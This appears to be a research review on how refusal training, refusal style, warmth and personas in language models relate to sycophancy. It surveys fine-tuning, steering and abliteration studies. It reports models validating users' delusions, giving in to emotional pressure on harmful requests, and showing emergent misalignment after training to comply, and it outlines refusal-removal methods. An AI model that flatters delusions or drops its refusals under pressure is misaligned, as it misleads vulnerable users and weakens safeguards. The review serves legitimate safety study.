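*Emergent Sycophancy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether the Oxford result extends to users who are losing touch with reality. The author collected 2,500 real user questions and had GPT-4o answer them, then added 250 harmful requests with refusals so that the training wouldn't erode the model's ability to refuse. The author made several versions of this dataset and trained a model on each:

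- a base version, with the replies as GPT-4o wrote them;
- a warm version and a cold version, with only the tone changed;
- an emoji version, with emojis added and the words left alone;
- a compliment version, with a compliment to the user placed before most of the replies and the rest left alone;
- a second emoji version, trained under system prompts that asked for a professional or serious tone. Training a model to use emojis despite such instructions tends to strengthen the habit.

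The base version provides the control that the Oxford study lacked, since any damage from fine-tuning itself should appear there too.

In the main test, Grok 3 followed one of nine scripts to play a user who became increasingly erratic over ten messages. A model judge rated how far each trained model pushed back or went along with the user's delusions. The warm version did noticeably worse than the base version, and the cold version did noticeably better. The compliment version and the second emoji version seemed slightly worse than the base, while the difference for the ordinary emoji version was well within the margin of error. A stronger judge and a second benchmark of the same kind gave similar results.

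The author ran each of the nine scripts 15 times to average out randomness in the replies. But repeating a script doesn't show how the models would handle a different one, so the experiment has only nine independent observations. That is enough to detect a large effect, but the smaller differences for compliments and emojis could easily be chance.

A judge might also mistake friendliness for agreement, so the author read some of the transcripts. The scores seemed reasonable, but the models were more alike than different. When a user described following whispers and meditating under the full moon, neither model suggested that anything might be wrong. The warm model called it a wonderful way to align with their energy, and the base model said that moon rituals could be powerful and might be an important part of the user's journey.

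The most interesting result for refusal style is that a system prompt telling an untrained model to add compliments raised sycophancy much more than training on compliments did.

How the training data was built probably explains much of this. GPT-4o had written the answers before anyone added a compliment, so the praise in each example had no influence on the answer after it. The trained model could learn to flatter the user in its first sentence without letting that affect the rest of its reply. The prompted model had no such training, and once it had called the user's question insightful, it wrote the rest of its reply as a continuation of that praise.

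This fits the context route, in which a model's own earlier words influence what it writes next. Pulipaka and colleagues report a similar pattern in longer conversations: 94% of the sycophantic failures that their judge identified came after the model's first reply. But users also apply more pressure as a conversation goes on, which could contribute to that pattern. The compliment result could also be explained by the system prompt. An instruction to praise people indicates what kind of assistant the operator wants, and the model may adopt that character throughout the reply. The author considers both this change of persona and the effect of the model's own words, but hadn't yet separated them. One way to do so would be to insert a compliment at the start of an untrained model's reply, with no instruction, and let the model continue.

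Llama-70B followed the same pattern in the Oxford study. Training it on replies rewritten to change their tone but not their content left its sycophancy unchanged, while a warm system prompt raised it. If this holds for refusals, how researchers produce warm refusals could matter as much as the warmth itself. Rewriting an existing refusal can change its tone without changing its content, but when a model writes a new, warm refusal, the tone can affect how much it concedes.

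The author also had trouble reproducing part of the Oxford study. A user's false claim changed some answers from right to wrong, but it changed a similar number from wrong to right, which would mean no net sycophancy. Some test questions were doubtful. One asks what happens if you open an umbrella indoors, and the judge could mark a model wrong for saying that people consider it bad luck.

The author had no access to the Oxford code or data and accepts that the replication may be at fault. The effect may also have been too small to detect. The trained models in the post appear to be versions of GPT-4o. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o's accuracy before warmth training fell by only 2.4 percentage points when users expressed false beliefs. On a set of 500 questions, that is a net change of 12 answers, which random variation between replies could hide.

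### Agreeable characters

Giving a model a character to play tests the later part of the persona route more directly. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 small models play each one. Each model first rated how agreeable the characters were, using a 40-item personality questionnaire. The researchers then measured how often each model agreed with users' opinions on 4,950 prompts, many of which ended with a question like "Don't you agree?"

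In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users significantly more often. The table shows eight of the models. The spread is the standard deviation of the characters' agreeableness scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Correlation | Spread of agreeableness | Agreement, no character | Average agreement, in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.20 | 36% | 5% |
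| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 0.20 | 12% | 6% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.42 | 0.06 | 41% | 17% |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 0.16 | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 0.08 | 37% | 59% |
| Yi 6B | −0.29 | 0.09 | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 0.21 | 39% | 40% |

Shah and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size and suggest that architecture and training matter more. Their figures also point to simpler explanations. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with every opinion, so its agreement couldn't vary with the character. Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B gave all the characters similar agreeableness scores, which suggests they barely distinguished a mediator from a critic. SmolLM3 distinguished the characters no better but still showed a moderate correlation, so failing to distinguish them can't be the whole explanation.

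GPT-OSS 20B distinguished the characters as well as Llama did, but its rate of agreement with users hardly varied between them (the standard deviation was 3 points), so its negative correlation reflects a very small difference. Even Llama's strong correlation corresponds to a modest effect. A character one standard deviation more agreeable than average agreed with users about 7 points more often.

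This isn't quite a test of tone, because the character descriptions covered personality as well as style of speech. A model told to play a confrontational critic was partly following instructions when it disagreed with people. The prompts also asked for opinions, and agreeing with a user's opinion isn't necessarily a mistake.

More surprisingly, Llama agreed less when playing almost any character than it did as an ordinary assistant, and nine of the 13 models agreed less on average when playing a character. The ordinary assistant is therefore not a neutral starting point, and training it towards a definite character, even a kind one, could make it less sycophantic.

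### Would warm refusals alone have the same effect?

These results make it plausible that warm refusals affect sycophancy, but there are good reasons to expect a smaller effect than when every reply is warm.

Ibrahim and colleagues included refusals among the replies they rewrote, partly to avoid training the models to stop refusing. They sampled equally from six types of conversation, so about 270 of the 1,617 conversations were labeled refusals. The number of real refusals was probably lower, because they identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I apologize", "Unfortunately" and "unable to", which also appear when a chatbot admits a mistake.

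These refusals might account for all of the extra sycophancy or none of it. The study can't show how much they contributed, because no version of the training data left them out or rewrote only them. *Emergent Sycophancy*, in which refusals make up 250 of the 2,750 examples, has the same limitation.

If every rewritten conversation in the Oxford study contributed equally to the 3.4-point effect, rewriting only the refusals would produce about a sixth of it, or 0.6 points, which a test of this size would probably miss. This is a rough estimate. Refusals are among the few replies in which a model has to disappoint someone, so they may well contribute a different amount than other conversations.

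The position of the warm words also matters. A model trained to be warm everywhere opens its answer to a factual question with sympathy, which can influence the rest of the answer. A model that is warm only when it refuses would answer the question about antibiotics in its usual tone, so in a fresh conversation there would be no warm words in the context to influence its answer.

Some evidence suggests that a tone taught for certain replies doesn't spread to others. Shi and colleagues trained another version of each model on conversations whose tone depended on the subject. On a test of replies to people seeking counselling, where higher scores mean more empathy, training on uniformly warm conversations raised Llama's score from 3.47 to 4.28, while the mixed version scored 3.36. The other two models showed the same pattern, so the warmth in the mixed data didn't make the models more empathetic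 even in counselling. However, the mixed data may have contained too few emotional exchanges for a fair test.

Kim and Kim come closest to changing only the refusals. Their training data also included 1,024 ordinary instructions, and they kept the replies to these the same. The structure of the refusals strongly affected how the models handled harmless questions that sound dangerous, but it barely affected unrelated tasks, with average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning varying by less than two points. Kim and Kim didn't measure sycophancy, so it's unclear whether refusal structure would affect it strongly or barely at all.

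Changing a model's tone may also change what it refuses. Ibrahim and colleagues searched responses to medical questions for refusal phrases and found 633 refusals from the original Llama-70B, 50 from the warm version and 710 from the cold one. The warm model may have answered questions that the original declined, or declined them in words the search didn't include. The researchers excluded these refusals when they calculated accuracy, so the warm and original models' scores don't cover exactly the same questions.

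Warm refusals could even have the opposite effect on sycophancy from warm answers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers might keep models accurate by training them on warm but honest disagreement, like that of a skilled therapist. Warm refusals that concede nothing might provide some of that training.

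## Does training a model not to refuse make it more sycophantic?

Training a model not to refuse probably makes some models more sycophantic. Models that have lost most of their ability to refuse often go along with users' delusions, and suppressing refusals in three small models worsened their sycophancy scores. But these experiments change whether models refuse rather than how they refuse, so they are only indirect evidence about refusal style.

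### Models that comply with everything

Researchers use helpful-only models to test for dangerous abilities, because an ordinary model would refuse many of the test questions. In June 2026, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger published a study of how such models behave in other respects. They tested five models: helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, a version of Qwen3-32B called Jinx, and an "abliterated" version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Abliteration weakens a model's refusals by editing its parameters directly, without training it on examples.

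At least four of the five models supported and validated users who expressed delusions. The exception seems to be Sonnet 4.5, which also still refused harmful requests most often. This only loosely fits the idea that losing refusals causes the validation, because the helpful-only Opus 4.5 also refused some harmful requests but still validated delusions.

Khursheed and colleagues suggest that a model trained not to refuse harmful requests can generalise to not questioning what users say, even when it is absurd. Refusing a request and correcting a user both withhold what the user hoped for, as when a model declines to forge a note or tells someone that antibiotics won't cure a cold.

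The five models alone aren't enough to establish this, because their developers haven't published how they were trained. Any of the confounders that affect comparisons between companies could also affect these results. The researchers therefore trained their own versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on examples of compliance with harmful requests, mixed with mathematics problems to preserve general ability. These models developed many of the same faults, including sycophancy.

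A control experiment replaced the compliance examples with the same quantity of benign ones. The control models still rarely complied with harmful requests, and they showed no egregious emergent misalignment, the tendency of a narrowly trained model to express harmful aims in unrelated conversations. So fine-tuning as such didn't cause the misalignment. The control is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because its reported results cover compliance and misalignment. Fine-tuning on harmless conversations can change how a model handles false beliefs, so the two sets of models also need to be compared on how they respond to delusions.

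Even in equal quantities, the compliance examples would differ from the benign ones both in teaching the models not to refuse and in containing harmful text. Training models to comply with harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon, would come closer to changing only the refusal decision.

The abliterated Qwen model complicates the researchers' explanation in a different way, because the editing didn't train it on examples of compliance that it could generalise from. If the editing made it more likely than the original Qwen3.5 to validate delusions, then refusing requests and challenging users probably depend on some of the same internal features, as the shared-representation route proposes.

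### A better character and less warmth

Many of these faults looked like symptoms of a muddled persona. When the user asked about a harmful request that Jinx or the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 had answered, the model often expressed regret and called its reply inappropriate. Most of the five models also kept helping with harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts.

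Khursheed and colleagues tried to fix this by giving the models a coherent character. They wrote a constitution, a document describing how a well-behaved helpful-only model should act, and trained the models on conversations about it. They also trained some versions on synthetic documents based on the constitution. The models became less misaligned, expressed regret less often, and got better at refusing when instructed to in a system prompt. Censorship of topics sensitive to the Chinese government also declined in the Qwen models.

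The models still often validated users' delusions, although part of the training was meant to prevent it. The versions trained on synthetic documents remained sycophantic even though they very rarely expressed regret and described themselves fairly consistently, which is evidence against incoherence as the cause. The training could still have caused sycophancy by changing the model's persona, because a coherent character can also be deferential. A constitution that requires a model to help with every request may leave it unclear when the model should contradict someone.

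The helpful-only models also expressed less care for users. In one test, a user described a breakup or a bereavement and then asked about something unrelated. Ordinary models almost always expressed sympathy as well as answering the question, while many helpful-only models just answered it. For example, the original Haiku 4.5 acknowledged the user's distress, but the version trained on both the constitution and the synthetic documents ignored it. A system prompt that emphasised empathy partly restored the sympathy.

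These models expressed less care, yet they validated delusions. If training affected sycophancy only through warmth, the loss of warmth should have made them less sycophantic. Something else must therefore be able to increase sycophancy, and the obvious candidate is a general reluctance to contradict users.

Warmth could still matter. Suppose losing warmth lowers the rate at which a model endorses delusions by 3 percentage points, while losing the habit of saying no raises it by 10. The rate would rise by a net 7 points, even though losing warmth had the effect we would expect from experiments on warm fine-tuning. The care test measures whether a model brings up a user's distress without being asked, so a model might fail it and still be warm when a user describes a delusion. Measuring warmth and delusion endorsement in the same conversations would make the argument stronger.

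### Suppressing refusals while a model runs

Steering offers a test without training. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) examined what else changes when someone steers a model towards one goal, such as suppressing refusals. The benchmark was later renamed SteeringSafety and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Its main experiments used five steering methods on three models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters: Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

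The side effects fell into several groups. "Social behaviours" included sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products, claiming to be human-like, and trying to keep the user talking. For each group, the researchers calculated the size of the side effects as the square root of the average squared change in score. They then separated the harmful changes from the beneficial ones:

overall² = harmful² + beneficial²

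The table shows the results of suppressing refusals, in percentage points, averaged over the models and methods.

| Group of tests | Overall | Harmful | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Normative judgement | 9.7 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

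Suppressing refusals changed social behaviours the most, and nearly all of the change was for the worse. Steering the same models to reduce hallucination or bias moved the social scores much less, by 4.2 and 3.7 points. Suppressing refusals therefore seems to affect social behaviour more than steering in general does, although it may have been a stronger intervention.

The 12.9 points combine the changes in four behaviours, including sycophancy, and squaring gives large changes extra weight. The change in sycophancy could therefore be anything from zero, if the other three behaviours accounted for the whole figure, to about 26 points, if only sycophancy changed. Siu and colleagues report that sycophancy did worsen, and they list it and claims to be human-like among the behaviours most affected.

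The averages also include many interventions that barely suppressed refusals. On the harmful requests used to tune the steering, two of the five methods made the models give unsafe replies between 54% and 80% of the time, while the other three never exceeded 7%. The researchers excluded one of the two effective methods for Gemma because it failed a safeguard against disrupting the model's ordinary replies. That left five combinations of model and method that suppressed refusals substantially and nine that hardly did.

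Comparing the two effective methods gives some reason to doubt that losing refusals was itself the cause. In Qwen-2.5-7B, both suppressed refusals to a broadly similar degree, but one had about half the side effects of the other per unit of suppression across all the tests. If the side effects came simply from no longer refusing, they should have been about as large with either method. However, the difference was much smaller in two smaller Qwen models, and it isn't specific to sycophancy.

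### How far the steering result can be trusted

The sycophancy test had 110 messages, so each message counts for 0.9 percentage points. GPT-4o judged whether each reply showed even slight dishonesty that reinforced the user's echo chamber. In earlier validation, its agreement with human annotators averaged a kappa of 0.71 across this family of tests. Siu and colleagues advise treating results on these tests as indicative trends, not precise measurements.

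The models also wrote at most 64 tokens, or about 50 words, so a reply that acknowledges the user's view before correcting it could end before the correction. If suppressing refusals made the openings longer or friendlier, more replies would look sycophantic even if the full versions would have reached the same conclusion.

Refusals could also hide sycophancy here, as they did in Nogueira and colleagues' study. If a model declines to write a one-sided post supporting a conspiracy theory, the judge has nothing to flag, but a version that can no longer refuse writes the post and may count as sycophantic. Scoring only the messages that both versions answered would remove this problem.

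Siu and colleagues call their analysis descriptive. It records which scores changed after each intervention but doesn't identify the mechanism. They hypothesize that the side effects come partly from shared mechanisms in how models interpret prompts. Because the experiments manipulated the models directly, they show that steering changed the scores, but not that it did so by changing refusals.

Testing whether inducing refusals changes sycophancy would have helped explain why suppressing them might make a model more sycophantic. Inducing refusals should make the model less sycophantic if the two behaviours share an internal direction, but more sycophantic if any strong disturbance increases sycophancy. The researchers chose interventions that matched earlier work on steering, so they suppressed refusals and didn't test inducing them.

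A sycophancy test on a model steered toward refusal would be hard to interpret if the steering were as strong as Joad and colleagues used. The model would refuse most of the test messages and would look independent-minded only because it wasn't answering. To be useful, the test would need steering weak enough that the model still answered nearly all the messages.

Steering experiments also provide little evidence about what a model learns in training. Siu and colleagues tried a variant that steers only when the prompt resembles those the steering was designed for. It often had much smaller side effects, including in Qwen when the target was refusal, perhaps because the steering mostly stays off during an ordinary conversation about a user's opinions. But a model trained to comply carries the change into every conversation, so these smaller side effects don't predict what training would do.

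### Could general damage explain the results?

Removing refusals may harm a model in ways unrelated to refusal. The model might then agree with users more because it is less confident in the right answer or worse at detecting false claims.

Some evidence counts against broad damage. In the steering experiments, reasoning scores hardly changed, and epistemic integrity, which covers belief in common misconceptions and distorting a text when asked to rephrase it, improved more than it worsened. The forum post *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* reports that many models score about the same on the usual benchmarks after careful abliteration.

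It also identifies a consistent exception, TruthfulQA. The post cites accuracy losses of 1.4 percentage points for Qwen-72B, 2.3 for Llama-3-70B, 2.4 for Gemma-7B and 3.5 for Yi-34B. These losses are small but relevant to sycophancy, because a model that more readily repeats a popular falsehood should also more readily accept it from a user. They aren't evidence of sycophancy in themselves, since the questions don't include a user's opinion.

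A more revealing test uses a task that gives models no reason to refuse. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had ordinary and abliterated versions of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B predict whether the shares of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in the coming week. Each version read the same analysts' briefs and the same debate between optimists and pessimists. The study covered 18 weeks and asked for each prediction five times, which gave 5,400 predictions per version and 21,600 in total.

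The ordinary versions never refused, so there were no refusals to remove. The abliterated versions still behaved differently:

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |

Fafuła argues that the extra optimism didn't come from general damage to the models, which should have produced noise and failures to follow instructions. Every reply was in the required format, and the optimism appeared consistently across both models, large and medium-sized companies, and weeks when the market rose or fell. The share of Gemma's replies naming a concrete event that would change its assessment did fall from 95% to 85%, but Qwen showed no such decline.

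Gemma's confidence fell very slightly and Qwen's rose. This makes it less likely that removing refusals merely made the models less inhibited, because then both should have sounded more confident.

The experiment weakens the case for general damage, but it also shows that abliteration can change a model's judgements even when refusing isn't an option. This is a problem for the studies of sycophancy, because a rise in sycophancy after abliteration could be another side effect rather than a result of the model no longer refusing.

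The extra optimism might be related to sycophancy. Fafuła acknowledges that it could reflect a broader shift towards positivity or agreeableness, which would need to be tested outside finance. A simple test to separate optimism from agreeableness would have a user say that a share will fall. An optimistic model would still predict a rise, while an agreeable one would be more likely to predict a fall.

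This study's results may not generalise far, because both abliterated models came from the same developer and the predictions involved only one role and one language, Polish. A researcher who commented on the helpful-only study ran an informal experiment with a more reassuring result: abliteration largely preserved a model's original tendencies.

Errors in the files distributed with a model can also look like side effects of removing refusals. Fafuła discarded a full set of Gemma predictions after finding that the abliterated version came with an outdated formatting file that garbled the system prompt. A similar error could explain why a downloaded "uncensored" model seems more sycophantic than the original, so it's worth checking for one before attributing the difference to the missing refusals.

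### What follows for refusal style

A model might become more sycophantic when it loses its refusals and yet be unaffected by changes in their wording.

The experiments do make it more important to hold the refusal decision constant when testing style, because Kim and Kim found that rewording the training examples can change whether a model refuses. If training on apologetic refusals made a model refuse less often, and refusing less often made it more sycophantic, the apologetic version would score higher on sycophancy even if its tone had no other effect. The training would still have caused the increase, but through the refusal decision.

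Khursheed and colleagues' explanation also gives a reason to expect criticism in refusals to affect sycophancy more than apology does. If a model that learns not to refuse also learns not to question people, then it may learn more independence from refusals that question the request than from refusals that only decline, whether curtly or apologetically. The helpful-only experiments are compatible with this hypothesis but don't test it.

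The most direct hint that wording matters comes from experiments that varied the compliant replies used in training. The researcher who commented on the helpful-only study also trained models to comply with harmful requests in different styles, and found that plain, neutral compliance produced much less misalignment than obedient or enthusiastic compliance. Khursheed and colleagues similarly found that misalignment depended on which model had written the compliant replies, even though the prompts were identical and they had checked that all the replies were harmful.

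In both cases the decision stayed the same, but something about the replies changed what the model learned. The outcome was misalignment rather than sycophancy, the first experiment was informal, and replies from different models may differ in content as well as style. But if eager compliance teaches a model something that neutral compliance does not, the same could plausibly be true of apologetic and neutral refusals.

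## Does sycophancy affect refusal instead, or do both have a common cause?

Sycophancy probably affects refusal when a user presses a model to comply. In the most direct experiment, models trained on sycophantic replies gave in to such pressure more often, but making models less sycophantic did not reliably increase their refusals of plain harmful requests. A compliant persona or the choice of training data might also change both behaviours, though the evidence comes from separate studies of each. Almost all of this research examines whether models refuse, not their refusal style.

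The direction of causation matters because a model that flatters people in general will probably also flatter them when it refuses. Its warm refusals would then be an effect of its sycophancy, and retraining it to refuse curtly might not change its other answers.

### Making a model less sycophantic without training it to refuse

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues tested the reverse direction in three Qwen3.5 base models, called 2B, 9B and 35B-A3B after their sizes in billions of parameters. They changed how much sycophancy each model learned, then measured its refusals. The procedure had five steps:

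1. Each model answered 1,400 requests twice, once under instructions to be sycophantic and once under instructions to be independent. The requests covered seven kinds of conflict, including bad plans, false premises and harmful requests.
2. The researchers broke the activations for each answer down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes an activation as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. They picked the feature whose strength differed most, on average, between the sycophantic and independent answers.
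3. They checked the feature by steering. In 2B, adding it turned 128 of 146 independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it turned 109 of 190 sycophantic answers independent.
4. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic replies and 1,000 ordinary instruction examples, adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model learned to predict the replies.
5. They stopped adding the direction and tested the trained model.

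Adding a sycophantic direction in order to reduce sycophancy sounds backwards. During training, the model's activation h becomes

h + βv

where v is the feature's direction, with length 1, and β is the dose. Suppose the sycophantic replies call for a value of 10 along this direction and the model starts at 2. Ordinary fine-tuning would have to raise the value by 8. If the researchers supply 5, training only has to raise it by 3, so the model is left at 5 once they take the extra away. With a dose of −5, training would have to raise the value to 15, and the model would end up more sycophantic than after ordinary fine-tuning.

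Small doses did have these opposite effects, although real training is messier. Averaged over three dose sizes, sycophancy was higher after negative doses than after positive ones by 36.8 percentage points in 2B, 6.5 in 9B and 41.0 in 35B-A3B. The same procedure with three random features per model produced no gap above 15 points.

### Refusing plain harmful requests

Wang and colleagues then gave the models 296 harmful requests and compared each model with the same model after ordinary sycophantic training without the added direction. In 35B-A3B, the added direction cut sycophancy by 53.5 percentage points (from 345 of 400 test replies to 131), while refusals rose by 1.7 points (from 237 of 296 to 242). In 2B, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusals fell by 7.1. In 9B, sycophancy fell by a large amount and refusals fell slightly.

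Negative doses made all three models more sycophantic, but refusals stayed the same in 9B, rose slightly in 35B-A3B and fell modestly in 2B.

Even the small increase in refusals in 35B-A3B may have nothing to do with sycophancy, because random features could increase them by as much or more. The five extra refusals could also be a chance difference between training runs. The researchers used a single random seed, so they couldn't measure that variation.

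The weak effect is surprising given how the feature was chosen. Harmful requests were one of the seven kinds of conflict, and the sycophantic answer to a harmful request is to comply. The feature therefore partly represents compliance with such requests, yet learning less of it did not reliably make the models refuse more.

But sycophancy may still affect plain refusals. In 2B, a dose of 5 lowered them by 7.1 points, while a dose of 10 raised them by 33.8. This reversal doesn't look like a simple consequence of lower sycophancy, and stronger doses may change a model in other ways.

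### Refusing under pressure

In a second test, the researchers added an emotional appeal to the end of each harmful request, urging the model to answer directly. The appeals drew on praise, trust, dependence or disappointment. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

| Model | Test | Before training | Ordinary sycophantic training | Training with added direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
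| 2B | Plain | 41.9 | 41.9 | 75.7 |
| 2B | Pressure | 65.2 | 57.4 | 75.0 |
| 9B | Plain | 87.2 | 78.4 | 76.7 |
| 9B | Pressure | 90.9 | 65.5 | 80.1 |
| 35B-A3B | Plain | 88.9 | 80.4 | 85.8 |
| 35B-A3B | Pressure | 91.9 | 64.2 | 90.5 |

Ordinary sycophantic training cut refusals under pressure by 7.8 points in the 2B model, 25.3 in the 9B and 27.7 in the 35B-A3B. Adding the direction prevented more than half of the loss in the 9B model and about 95% of it in the 35B-A3B. With the direction added, the 2B model refused more often than it had before any training.

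Before sycophantic training, all three models refused more often under pressure than without it, perhaps because the pleading made the requests look more suspicious. After training, the same pleading made the two larger models refuse less often, by about 13 and 16 points. Training therefore changed how these two models responded to pleading, as well as making them refuse fewer plain requests.

The two tests probably give different results because a plain request mainly tests whether the model recognises harm and declines, while an appeal also tests whether it keeps refusing when that means disappointing someone. This makes the appeal much closer to a test of sycophancy. Similarly, a model may correctly say that antibiotics won't cure a cold, then back down when the user insists.

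Obedience could explain part of the loss, since the appeals also told the model what to do. Half of the training examples were ordinary instructions, which might have made the models more obedient. No model was trained on independent replies to the same messages for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from sycophancy and how much from fine-tuning in general.

The evidence that the added direction protects refusals has further weaknesses. The doses in the table are 10, 80 and 30, compared with 5, 40 and 5 for the plain-request results described earlier. The dose for 35B-A3B is twice the highest at which Wang and colleagues saw no obvious deterioration in its replies, although only 2% of that version's replies were repetitive or unclear. They call the revised training recipes exploratory. They also didn't report results for random features under pressure, so a strong push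 in any direction might have limited what the models learned and protected their refusals just as well.

Chance differences between requests are a less likely explanation. Both trained versions of 35B-A3B refused 235 of the requests when they came without an appeal. Under pressure, the ordinary version alone gave harmful help on 54 of these, and the other version alone did so on none.

All three models come from one family, and model families can respond differently to pressure. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged two models' correct answers to trivia questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer more often after "Are you sure?" than after an emotional appeal (49.7% compared with 37.7%). Llama-3.2-1B switched more often after the emotional appeal (52.4% compared with 37.8%).

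None of these results shows whether sycophancy changes refusal style. Wang and colleagues' judge counted as a refusal any explicit refusal or safe redirection that withheld harmful help, however flattering its wording, so a model could have become far more apologetic without its score changing.

### Could a persona or training data change both?

A general habit of compliance could make a model both sycophantic and easy to talk out of refusing. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* hints at such a habit. When a user objected to an answer and named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. A model that weighed the objection as evidence should have kept its firmly held answers more often, so the researchers interpret this as compliance. They didn't test whether the same models also gave in when users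 objected to a refusal.

Persona is another possible common cause. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters towards a compliant persona, and both refused far fewer harmful requests. Removing the persona's direction in certain later layers largely restored their refusals, while removing a random direction did not. However, many of the replies that replaced refusals were incoherent, so fewer refusals didn't always mean that the models complied.

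In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steering towards critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge lowered sycophancy, but steering Gemma 2 27B towards agreeable roles (a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator) barely raised it. Qwen 3 32B is harder to interpret because it already chose the sycophantic answer 84% of the time, which left little room for an increase. Random directions also made Qwen less sycophantic on average, so some of the benefit of the critical roles in that model may come from the disturbance steering causes rather than from the roles themselves.

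These two studies don't establish a common cause, because one measured refusal, the other measured sycophancy, and they used different personas. Since agreeable roles had little effect on sycophancy in Gemma, a compliant persona that suppresses refusals wouldn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic. Steering the same model towards one persona and measuring both behaviours would be a much better test.

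Training data could also affect both. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training made some models more sycophantic while leaving their refusals of harmful requests about the same. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) rewrote replies with the same warmth instructions and found that compliance with harmful requests rose by 9 and 14 points in two models and fell by 25 and 39 points in two others.

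The users in the training conversations also mattered. In another version of the data, GPT-4o made the users blunt and sceptical and the assistant warm and calming. Models trained on this version had a rate of compliance with harmful requests 8 to 29 points lower than models trained on the ordinary warm replies. Cheung and Yang argue that warmth leads to compliance because the two usually occur together in training conversations, and that training on conversations between a warm assistant and difficult users can separate them.

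The instructions for this version also told GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when needed. That may not explain the improvement, because a third version, which changed only the users' messages, reduced harmful compliance even further in three of the four models. This suggests that a model can learn something about when to comply from the kind of user it learns to answer, even if the replies stay the same.

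The way Cheung and Yang counted refusals is a bigger problem for a study of style. In this test, they counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and as compliance otherwise, so a model that apologises more can appear to refuse more. When a user asked for help with a violent act, one of the warm, calming models replied that it was really sorry but wasn't sure what the user meant, and offered to help if they explained. Cheung and Yang present this as a warm refusal, but it reads more like confusion than a decision to decline.

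### Do refusal and sycophancy share internal machinery?

Steering towards sycophancy can also push a model away from refusal. If w is the steering vector, α is its strength and θ is the angle between w and the refusal direction, the model's position along the refusal direction changes by

α × |w| × cos θ

With a vector of length 1, a strength of 10 and a cosine of −0.3, the model moves 3 units away from refusal.

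*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy vectors point partly against the refusal direction, and that steering with them generally made models comply with more harmful requests. Across vectors for a range of traits, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction correlated strongly with its effect on harmful compliance in five of the six models tested (−0.92 to −0.95), but there was no clear relationship in the smallest model. Removing the part of a vector that overlapped with refusal reduced its effect on harmful compliance, which is good evidence that the overlap was partly responsible. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), suppressing refusals made models more sycophantic, so the link seems to work in both directions.

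But this overlap may not be essential to sycophancy. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) studied steering vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. Steering with these vectors also made models comply with more harmful requests, and Li and Kasneci could remove most of that effect while largely preserving the intended behaviour. If steering a model towards self-awareness has this side effect, finding it for sycophancy is weak evidence of a special connection between sycophancy and refusal. Steering a model to make its refusals curt might likewise change how often it refuses.

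Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu examined circuits, the sets of internal connections that carry a behaviour, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After they removed the refusal direction's signal, a circuit of 699 of the 260,956 connections was enough to restore it. The smallest circuit that passed the same test for sycophancy had 16,451 connections. None of the circuits they tried passed for a second sycophancy direction, which was taken from the model's replies rather than its prompts.

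Sycophancy therefore seems to depend on a broader set of computations than refusal does, so a single small mechanism is unlikely to produce both. However, the researchers compared the sizes of the circuits and did not count the connections they share, so most of a small refusal circuit could still lie inside a large sycophancy circuit.

A circuit of only 2,998 connections transmitted nearly the full effect of steering against sycophancy, but producing sycophancy normally seems to involve far more of the model. Steering experiments alone would not have revealed this difference.

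Different kinds of sycophancy may overlap with refusal to different degrees. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments, steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 points across layers, while the largest change in either praise or agreement with correct claims averaged only 1.0 point. The separation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. A vector built from mixed examples can still shift several kinds of sycophancy at once, and Wang and colleagues' feature may do this, since they chose it using seven kinds of conflict. Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't test refusals, so their results don't show which kind of sycophancy is closest to refusal.

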